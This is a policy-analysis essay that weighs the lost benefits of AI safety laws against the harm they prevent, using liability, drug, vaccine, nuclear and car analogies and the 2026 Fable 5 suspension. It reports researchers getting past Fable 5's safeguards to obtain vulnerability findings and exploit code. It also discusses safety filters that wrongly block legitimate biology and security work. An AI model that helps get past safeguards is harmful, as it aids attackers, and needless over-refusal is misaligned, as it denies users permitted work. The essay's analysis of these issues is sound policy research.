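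Seven years is still a long time to wait for a better heart valve. An AI model is also harder to divide into product categories than a device company's catalogue. A device company sued over a hip joint can go on developing pacemakers, but an AI developer sued over its model's help with a virus may have customers who use the same model to write software. The developer would have to block some answers, change the model for everyone or accept the risk.

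### Suppliers that stopped selling

The best evidence for the objection comes from the medical-implant industry of the early 1990s. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, used about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont in each device. DuPont's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients and their spouses then brought 651 suits against DuPont, which had far more money. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

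*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont then stopped selling materials for permanent implants and other large suppliers followed. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The shortage also affected companies whose products were unrelated to jaw implants.

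The economists compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants because problems with those devices had started the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Patenting of polymers did not fall, because the suppliers still had their much larger markets in cars, textiles and electrical goods. The economists estimated the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

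Their model shows why a supplier would give up a market instead of charging more. Suppose a supplier has no production costs and sells *1 − p* units to implant makers at price *p*. Its profit is highest at a price of 0.5, where it sells 0.5 units. An expected liability of *l* per unit raises the most profitable price to *(1 + l)/2*. If *l* is 0.4, the price rises to 0.7 and sales fall to 0.3. If *l* is above 1, no price is profitable, so the supplier leaves this market and continues to sell to everyone else.

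A frontier developer is in a similar position, because it sells one general-purpose input to thousands of trades. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year, including $50 million from biology laboratories. If it expected lawsuits over biology to cost more than $50 million a year, it could block detailed biology answers and keep 99.5 per cent of its revenue. It would still sell the model and have little reason to stop improving it, but the public would lose some of the medical research on which the objection depends. A developer is probably more likely to restrict one use than to withhold the whole model.

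Congress responded in 1998 by exempting material suppliers from liability unless they helped design or make the implant. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. The recovery suggests that liability had been an obstacle, though the economists present it as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the law's effect.

### The whooping-cough vaccine

The American vaccine market had a similar crisis in the 1980s. Parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that the whooping-cough component had caused brain damage. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), parents filed nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual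 sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

This was close to the first worked example. Vaccinating a child also protects babies who are too young for the vaccine, and their parents pay the manufacturer nothing for that protection. The benefit to others was large, but the manufacturer's profit was small, and the liability it feared was larger than that profit. Later research gave little support to the claim that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage, so much of the liability was for harm the vaccine probably hadn't done.

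The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 required families to go through a compensation programme, funded by a tax on each dose, before they could sue a manufacturer. The vaccine stayed on sale, but the episode had no comparison group, so it doesn't isolate the effect of liability as the implant study does.

The vaccine and implant industries both faced hundreds of claims about injuries to individual patients. A catastrophic-harm provision concerns a disaster that may never happen, and if it did, the developer's assets would limit what it paid. A developer might therefore worry less about such a disaster than DuPont did about 651 suits. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also give victims no right to sue over a breach. The vaccine and implant cases are most relevant to proposals for broad private liability, especially if courts can't easily tell whether a model contributed to the harm.

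### Fewer lawsuits and fewer deaths

The objection is ultimately about lives. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd compared accidental deaths, excluding those involving motor vehicles, in American states that did and did not limit lawsuits between 1981 and 2000. Viscusi reports that the reforms were associated, on balance, with 24,000 fewer deaths over the two decades. Caps on damages for pain and suffering and product liability reforms were among the measures linked to lower death rates. One possible reason is that less costly lawsuits make drugs, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find.

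The reforms may not explain all of this striking number, because states chose whether and when to adopt them. A state that limited lawsuits may also have been getting richer or improving its hospitals, and either change could have reduced deaths. The study also covers everyday accidents, which happen often enough each year to compare, so it can't be used to estimate how liability would affect the risk of an event that has never happened. Someone citing it against an AI law would have to argue that the AI model resembles the products that lawsuits had made scarce.

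Doctors and scientists have also blamed liability for the lack of some medicines. In an encyclopedia article on product liability, Viscusi cites a 1990 report in which the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the United States was ten years behind Europe in developing new contraceptives, partly because of liability costs. This conclusion was an expert judgement, and the report included no estimate of how much sooner the contraceptives would have arrived without those costs.

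### What compliance costs an AI developer

Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, costs around $100 million, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). The newest models cost more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for this year's training programmes, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

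Published estimates of compliance costs are much smaller. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites a figure of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems into line with the EU's AI Act, which would be about half a per cent of a $100 million training run. It also cites an estimate that the Act could add up to 17 per cent to development costs. That would be $17 million for a $100 million model, and the two estimates match only for a project costing about €2.4 million. Neither estimate was specifically about frontier models, and a percentage from a small project won't apply to a large one if most of the work is writing documents.

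No comparable estimate exists for SB 53. Suppose a developer needs ten more employees at $500,000 each, or $5 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of revenue for a company just above the act's $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.05 per cent for one with revenue of $10 billion. Costs like these reduce profits, but they would rarely stop a company from releasing a model it has already paid to train.

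A model expected to earn $1 billion a year brings in about $19 million a week, so a delay could cost a company more than the staff needed to finish its reports on time, which gives it good reason to hire them. But *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that AI systems are growing and changing too quickly for human experts to check by hand, however much a company spends, and that developers will need software to do it. If so, hiring more people may not be enough to prevent delays under laws that require detailed checks. SB 53 requires less checking than the European rules because it lets developers choose their own tests.

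Some companies may arrange their work so that a duty doesn't apply to them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs and heavy fines together encourage companies to satisfy the letter of the law while avoiding as much of it as they can. For instance, if a computation threshold ignores later training, a developer could start with a model just below the limit and improve it afterwards. The public would then get the model on time but without the protection the law was meant to provide. An analyst who assumed that every developer either complied or withdrew would overestimate both the lost benefit and the prevented harm.

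Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and argues that clear rules can speed up innovation, while uncertain liability paralyses it. He relies partly on companies' own reports that good internal rules streamline their work, and partly on research into environmental regulation, including a review that found such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. Neither shows how a disclosure law affects a frontier developer. But his distinction between clear duties and uncertain liability fits the implant case, in which DuPont kept winning in court and still decided that the market wasn't worth the trouble.

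### Releases under SB 53 and delays in Europe

Developers have kept releasing frontier models since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A federal export order, not California's act, interrupted access to one of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, in June. The continued releases are good evidence that the act hasn't stopped frontier development, but they can't rule out delays of a few days or weeks, or the quiet removal of a feature before launch.

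No causal study has measured the act's effect, and one would be hard to do. The act covers perhaps five to eight large developers, which are also subject to other laws, investors' demands and their own safety policies. Researchers would need to compare them with similar developers that the act doesn't cover, and there are hardly any. A change in release dates could as easily come from a shortage of chips or a failed safety test.

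Companies have launched several AI products in Europe months after launching them elsewhere, but the best-known delays arose from privacy disputes rather than rules on catastrophic harm. Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, about two months after its wide international launch, because it first had to answer questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator. Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 after the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. It released the assistant there in March 2025 with fewer features.

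Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in Europe because of the Digital Markets Act. That competition law requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their products to rivals. European iPhone users got the features in spring 2025, about five months after Americans. Apple was also in a wider dispute with the European Commission over the law, so it had a reason to let customers experience the law's drawbacks.

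All three delays came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so it would be a mistake to attribute them to Article 55 on this evidence. A company might have delayed a product in 2024 because it expected those duties, but showing this would require separate evidence.

The delays do show that large companies will keep a product out of the EU, a market of about 450 million people, when the legal risk is high enough. EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the Digital Markets Act up to 10 per cent. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fines would be $2 billion and $5 billion. SB 53's maximum is $1 million for each violation. The AI Act's limit of 3 per cent for general-purpose models is much closer to the privacy fines, so the Act's Article 55 is more likely than SB 53 to change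 a launch date.

Threats to leave are weaker evidence. Abiri cites a May 2023 Reuters report in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if its rules were too strict, but OpenAI still serves Europeans. A study could compare how long American models take to reach Europe before and after August 2025, separating those above the AI Act's computation threshold from those below it. Privacy and competition law apply to both groups, so a delay that grew only for models above the threshold would suggest that the AI Act was the cause.

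### When the burden falls on businesses that use the model

A rule can reduce a model's use even if the developer releases it on time. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company deciding how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. A more capable AI earns the company more, but a break-in also causes more damage because the company has given the AI wider access to its systems. The damage includes any liability the law imposes.

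In Choi's equations, a company that chooses its security spending well uses AI to the extent *θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)*, provided that *λθ* is above 1. Here *θ* is the AI's capability, *μ* is how well prepared the company is to use it, and *λ* is the severity of a break-in. With *μ* at 5 and *λ* at 4, use falls from 3 to 2 as capability rises from 1 to 4, and returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9. If *λ* falls to 1, use at capability 4 triples to 6. These numbers have no real-world units, but they illustrate how companies might respond to higher liability by using better AI less, and how limiting the AI's access to their systems could reverse that.

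Moving liability from users to the producer can also have the unexpected effect of increasing the use of a risky product. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) studied state laws that shifted liability from doctors towards drug companies. A company that charges one price nationwide won't raise it much because of one small state. Doctors in that state, with less to fear from lawsuits, may then prescribe more of a risky drug. A state AI law that moved liability from local businesses to a national developer could similarly increase the use of a risky model there.

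Rules aimed at users can also lower safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist, such as a health company, that adapts it. The developer first invests in the AI's performance and safety, then the specialist adds to both, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

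Suppose that without regulation the developer brings safety to 4 and the specialist raises it to 6. A rule now requires the specialist to reach at least 5, which the product already exceeds. The developer knows the specialist must reach 5 whatever level it starts from, so the developer stops at 2 and saves the money. The specialist now has more ground to make up and raises safety only to 5, so the rule has reduced safety from 6 to 5. Laufer and colleagues prove that, under a broad range of assumptions about costs, some weak rule on specialists will backfire in this way.

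In the model, the problem never arises when the regulator sets a safety minimum for the developer alone. Suitable minimums for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, because each knows the other must do some of the safety work. But if the minimum is too high, a company may abandon the product, which is what opponents of these laws fear.

Most catastrophic-harm provisions apply to developers, so this kind of backfiring is a stronger argument against replacing them with light rules on users than against the provisions themselves. The model is a poor guide to how much SB 53 improves safety, because the act sets no minimum level of safety. The model also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. A hospital can check an AI system's advice about doses, but it can't easily make up for a developer's failure to stop the same system from helping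 a stranger grow a dangerous virus.

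## What the public loses when an AI model is delayed or withheld

When a rule keeps a model from its users, the public loses whatever the model would have done in that time that nothing else could do. The size of the loss is a product of four factors:

*loss = b × t × u × r*

Here *b* is the benefit the model would bring in a year, *t* is the length of the delay in years, *u* is the share of the benefit that comes from the affected uses, and *r* is the share of that benefit that no other model can replace. Suppose a model would prevent 2,000 deaths a year. A rule delays the medical uses that account for half of this benefit by three months, and other models can do four-fifths of that work in the meantime. The delay would then lead to 50 deaths that the model would have prevented (2,000 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2). An opponent of the rule who cited all 2,000 deaths would overstate the loss by a factor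 of 40.

Errors in the factors also multiply. If each factor could be half or twice its estimate, the true loss could be anywhere from about 3 to 800 lives.

### How people misjudge the four factors

The yearly benefit of a model changes as people adopt it. Suppose a model prevents 10 deaths in its first month, 20 in its second and so on up to 120 in its twelfth, when a successor replaces it, for a total of 780. If the developer releases it three months late and the successor still arrives on time, hospitals use it for only nine months and it prevents 450 deaths. The delay therefore results in 330 more deaths, although the model would have prevented only 60 in its first three months. The right value for *b* is the yearly benefit once the model is in full use, and an estimate based on early sales will be too low.

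The length of the delay is easy to exaggerate, because only the time the rule adds counts. The loss also stops growing when a rival releases an equally good model, even if the rule holds the first one back for longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in late 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. But a chemist can't tell from an average over many tests when a rival will match the withheld model at designing molecules.

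A developer may block only questions about growing viruses and leave every other use of a model intact. Yet people estimating the public's loss often set the share of affected uses at 100 per cent without noticing. That share should also reflect the value of the uses, not the number of requests. Questions about viruses might be one request in a thousand and still account for a tenth of the medical benefit.

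In most cases, users can do most of the same tasks with a slightly weaker model, so the public loses the difference in quality. Objectors tend to overestimate this loss by assuming that users have no alternative, and supporters tend to underestimate it by assuming that any other model will do. A rival developer may also be subject to the same rule, as foreign carmakers were in the dispute over fuel economy and large cars.

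### Medical advances from smaller systems

People most often overstate the yearly benefit by crediting frontier models with the achievements of specialised systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a small neural network on about 2,300 molecules and used it to find halicin, a compound that killed drug-resistant bacteria in mice. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used an AI system for reading mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers than those who didn't, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower.

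SB 53 doesn't cover these systems because none of them is a general-purpose model. If AI prevents 10,000 deaths a year and specialised systems account for 9,000 of them, an objector can count at most the other 1,000 as a benefit that SB 53 could put at risk.

The line between frontier and specialised models is slightly blurred. A biologist might use a frontier model to write the code for a specialised one, or to choose which of the specialised model's suggestions to test first. If that saves two months, the frontier model's contribution is those two months, not the whole discovery.

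### Measured benefits of general-purpose models

Some of the best field evidence for general-purpose models comes from Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues at OpenAI and Penda Health, covers 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment than those without it. The researchers calculated that using the tool in all of Penda's clinics would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year.

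That is a large improvement in the quality of care, but the study did not show that patients recovered better. Patients in the group with the tool were slightly less likely to report still feeling unwell, but the difference could have been due to chance. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result.

When patients use a model without a clinician, the benefit may disappear. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, and did no better than people who used a search engine or another method of their choice. Some users left out important symptoms, and others failed to pick out the right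 suggestion. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, a model's score on a medical exam is a poor estimate of *b*.

The Kenyan result also shows why the loss from a delay depends on what clinicians can use instead. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so a law that delayed a new model today would not take the existing tool away from Penda's clinicians. If the new model would cut diagnostic errors by 20 per cent instead of 16, it would prevent errors in about 5,500 more visits a year, and a three-month delay would leave errors in about 1,400 visits. Counting the new model's full benefit as lost would make that figure five times as high.

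### Drugs that companies never developed

Economists have studied the harm from delay for longer in medicine than in any other field. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before they could sell it. It also removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decision. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

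To estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, Peltzman used data from before 1963 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of recent drugs already on sale. From this he calculated that companies would have introduced about 41 a year after 1962, or 25 more than they did. A comparison with Britain provides a rough check. The United States had 13 per cent more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many between 1966 and 1971.

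Peltzman then put a value on the missing drugs by estimating consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they do pay. A patient who would pay $10 for a prescription that costs $4 gains $6. From prices and market shares, he estimated that one year's new drugs gave buyers $51.9 million of surplus annually before the law and $9.9 million after it. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, losing that $42 million every year is the same as losing $420 million at once.

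The law also saved people from paying for drugs that didn't work, so Peltzman subtracted those savings, which were small. If many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors should have stopped prescribing them as they gained experience, but sales held up over the first four years. Hospitals, where expert committees often chose the drugs, ended up buying them about as heavily as everyone else. The net loss was between $330 million and $400 million a year, roughly the effect of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

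Peltzman warned readers to treat these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. He left the law's effects on drug safety to a separate work, so the total omits any deaths or birth defects that stricter testing prevented. His test for useless drugs also favors the companies, because doctors can go on prescribing a drug for years in the mistaken belief that it works.

A law on AI could have a similar effect if it made developers pay for extensive testing before they earned anything. Peltzman's result also suggests that a count of delayed releases would miss part of the loss, because a developer might decide not to train a model at all. Most of the drugs missing after 1962 probably never reached the application stage, whereas the vaccine makers that left the market in the 1980s withdrew a product that doctors already used.

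But the 1962 law created a demanding licensing system, whereas SB 53 requires no licence. Drugs are also harder to replace than models. Several general-purpose models can usually attempt the same task, but a patient who needs a heart drug that no company has developed can't use a cancer drug instead.

### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. A stricter standard of proof makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Regulators usually accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether that standard suits every disease. They used national data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from both mistakes, then calculated which standard would minimise the expected harm.

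For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. It would let through 239 to 278 of every 1,000 useless drugs, compared with 25 under the usual standard. Patients with advanced pancreatic cancer rarely survive for long, so a drug that fails does them little harm compared with never getting one that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, stricter than the usual one. An earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gave 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

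The results do not support a general claim that regulators are too cautious. Montazerhodjat and Lo called such criticism "uninformed and vacuous" unless the critic specifies the burden of the disease. The right amount of caution with AI likewise depends on what people are waiting for. A developer can't give one general-purpose model a different release date for each disease, though it can set different filters for different subjects or customers.

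It would be hard to repeat this calculation for AI. The economists could look up how many years of healthy life pancreatic cancer takes, but nobody has comparable figures for the harm from wrongly releasing a model. Another difference is that a drug's risk, like the rabies vaccine's, falls mainly on the people who may benefit from it.

### Nuclear plants and what replaced them

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors. Power companies burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions with different price rises to estimate how higher prices affected health. People used less electricity, some heated their homes less, and more people died in very cold weather. The economists estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014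 in 21 cities that held 28 per cent of Japan's population.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, their Cato Institute summary of the study, compares this with a projected 130 deaths from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation. The total, 1,362, is slightly more than the number of deaths in the 21 cities. The economists' claim that higher prices probably killed more people than the accident within four years therefore depends on extending the estimate to the whole country, which would give roughly 4,600 deaths. That is reasonable if people elsewhere reacted to prices in the same way. But closing the other reactors could not undo the accident, so those deaths should be compared with the harm from future accidents that the closures prevented.

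Germany closed ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data and machine learning to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists estimated the cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. This version of the study is the source of the widely quoted figure of 1,100 deaths a year, as in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

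The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so it should not be combined with the earlier number of deaths. Pollution deaths still make up most of the cost. Even at the lower figure, policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. Yet more than 81 per cent of Germans supported the closures in a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite.

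In both countries, the government stopped a working technology because it feared a rare disaster, and the replacement also caused harm. The same could happen if an order took an AI model with strong safeguards offline. Some programmers might switch to a downloadable model with no safeguards, and counting only the lost benefits would leave out that added danger.

The substitute for an AI model may be worse than the model itself. The economists could ignore any loss of quality because electricity from coal works as well as electricity from a reactor. They also had decades of research on how many people coal smoke kills. Nobody can yet predict with similar confidence what an AI model's users will do without it, or how many of them will come to harm.

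### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a non-profit research organisation, compared allowing automated cars on the road when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They simulated road deaths over several decades under hundreds of combinations of assumptions, such as how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Over the long run, allowing the cars early never led to more deaths than waiting, and under some assumptions it saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

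The first self-driving cars would save few people. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10 per cent safer and drive 5 per cent of the miles would prevent about 200 deaths. Most of the advantage of an early start comes later, because the cars spread sooner and their makers learn from experience. AI developers also learn from release, because millions of users will find faults that a small group of testers missed.

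The comparison works well for ordinary mistakes, such as bad advice on a rash, but much less well for catastrophes. Kalra and Groves assumed that the automated cars were safer than the drivers they replaced. If a new model makes an epidemic more likely, releasing it early may increase deaths. Car crashes also happen often and kill a few people at a time, so a regulator that allowed a dangerous car would soon notice and could order a recall. A model's first catastrophe might kill thousands before anyone could learn from it.

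### Nineteen days without Fable 5

An export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. Officials acted because they feared misuse. The order did not rest on a catastrophic-harm provision, but the public lost access much as it would have if officials had used a power to stop a model.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

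The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on 12 June and took effect immediately. It applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, which raised *u* in the formula to 100 per cent.

Users could still turn to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model open to the public, and to other companies' existing models. But switching takes work for a business that has built a model into its software. National Law Review advised companies to check first whether their contracts, data rules and testing procedures allowed the replacement. The newest rival, GPT-5.6, wasn't freely available either, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced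 AI models*).

The order also raised a concern about the people who protect computer systems. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that these defenders use the ability in question every day, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability. In the company's later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited one of them.

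The company ran these tests on its own product while it was trying to get an order lifted. If the results are right, attackers and defenders could both have used another model for that kind of task, so the order prevented little harm and defenders lost little. Defenders' serious loss would have been Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A hospital network that relied on a Mythos 5 user to look for flaws had no equal substitute.

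A group of American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, after 14 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives a figure for what users lost. Even the defenders would find their loss hard to measure, because they had used Mythos 5 for only three days before the order and had little to compare with. The formula can still show what the loss depends on. Suppose Fable 5 would bring the public $2 billion in benefits a year. Nineteen days without it would then lose the public about $104 million. If other models could do 90 per cent of the work, the loss would fall to about $10 million, plus the cost of switching. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, which would raise the loss to about $25 million on the same assumptions, again before switching costs.

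Some of the loss continued after the 19-day suspension ended. To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Filters that block legitimate work

A filter that stops dangerous requests will also stop some harmless ones, because the two can look alike. A scientist making a live vaccine has to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

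When the filter blocked a question to Fable 5, a less capable model answered instead, so the user lost the difference between the two answers. If the filter blocked all 100 of a laboratory's problems, and Fable 5 could have solved 60 of them and the weaker model 50, the laboratory would get ten fewer solutions.

According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. Suppose the delay would have lasted two months and, as before, that the model brings $2 billion in benefits a year. Holding it back would have cost about $333 million, before counting any replacements people could have used. If biology accounts for 5 per cent of the benefit, blocking only biology for those two months would cost about $17 million. If biology accounts for half, the cost rises to $167 million, so blocking biology is much better than delay only when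 most of the benefit comes from other subjects.

On 7 August Anthropic introduced a narrower filter, which in the company's tests sent about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to the weaker model. People could get help from Fable 5 with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks. But the filter still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

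The 85 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how much of the benefit was restored. The weaker model could probably answer most questions about a cholesterol test nearly as well. The questions that stayed blocked include those most likely to lead to a new medicine.

The filters for Fable 5.1, the next version, block 60 per cent fewer harmless security requests, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This is partly because the company now lets users ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic also set up a programme with the American government to give biologists wider access.

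A law is responsible for this loss only if the developer would otherwise have allowed the work. Anthropic attributed its biology filter to the risk of biological weapons. But if a developer wanted to remove a filter that had become needlessly strict and kept it for fear of a penalty, the law would be responsible for the research lost from then on.

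## How much harm the rules could prevent

A law that delays a useful model may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. How much it prevents depends on three quantities that people on both sides often run together:

*prevented harm = p × s × f*

The harm a rule prevents in an average year is the yearly probability that a covered model contributes to a catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the catastrophe and the share of the probability that the rule removes. Suppose the probability is 1 in 1,000, the catastrophe would kill 20,000 people, and the rule removes 5 per cent of the probability. The rule would then prevent one death a year on average (0.001 × 20,000 × 0.05). A supporter who cited all 20,000 deaths would be ignoring both the small chance of the disaster and the small effect of the rule.

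Showing that a risk is severe doesn't show that a particular rule would reduce it. A law that makes the mayor of a town below a volcano publish an evacuation plan won't prevent an eruption, and it saves lives only if people can follow the plan. An AI rule might also make a disaster less harmful without making it less likely, for example by getting a warning to hospitals sooner, and an estimate of the harm the rule prevents should include that effect.

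The size of a catastrophe is hard to summarise in one number, because SB 53 covers any event with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, however large. If nine in ten such events killed 100 people and the tenth killed a million, the average would be 100,090 deaths, almost all from the tenth. Two analysts with very different averages may disagree only about whether an event that large is possible.

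The share of harm that a rule prevents depends partly on what attackers would do instead. If a covered model refuses to help, an attacker may turn to a downloadable model that the law doesn't cover. A filter that would otherwise stop ten attacks stops only five if half the attackers find an equally good substitute.

### What developers find in their own models

Developers test new models against thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a threshold. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both decisions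 were precautions, so counting the models that developers treat as above a threshold overstates how many they know to be dangerous.

The findings on cyberattacks are based more on what models have done. According to a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex triggered the "high" cybersecurity level in the company's framework (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. CSIS reports that this prompted the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release, though the White House's June order made such reviews voluntary.

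A threshold finding covers only part of *p*. Suppose 50 people a year want to start an epidemic. One in ten gets past a model's safeguards, one in 100 of those makes a working virus, and one in ten of those viruses kills more than 50 people. The yearly probability of a catastrophe is then about 1 in 200 (50 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1). A developer's biology tests bear mainly on whether the laboratory work would succeed, and they can't measure how many people want to try.

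Developers also assess the risks of their own models. A company may prefer to find that the risk is low, because a finding of high risk obliges it to pay for safeguards, although claiming that its model is dangerously capable can impress customers.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model can pass a written virology test and still be of little use to someone doing lab work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

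The participants worked alone in a laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they tried to produce was a harmless one used in research. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks.

In the trial, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The trial found no significant benefit from the models. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

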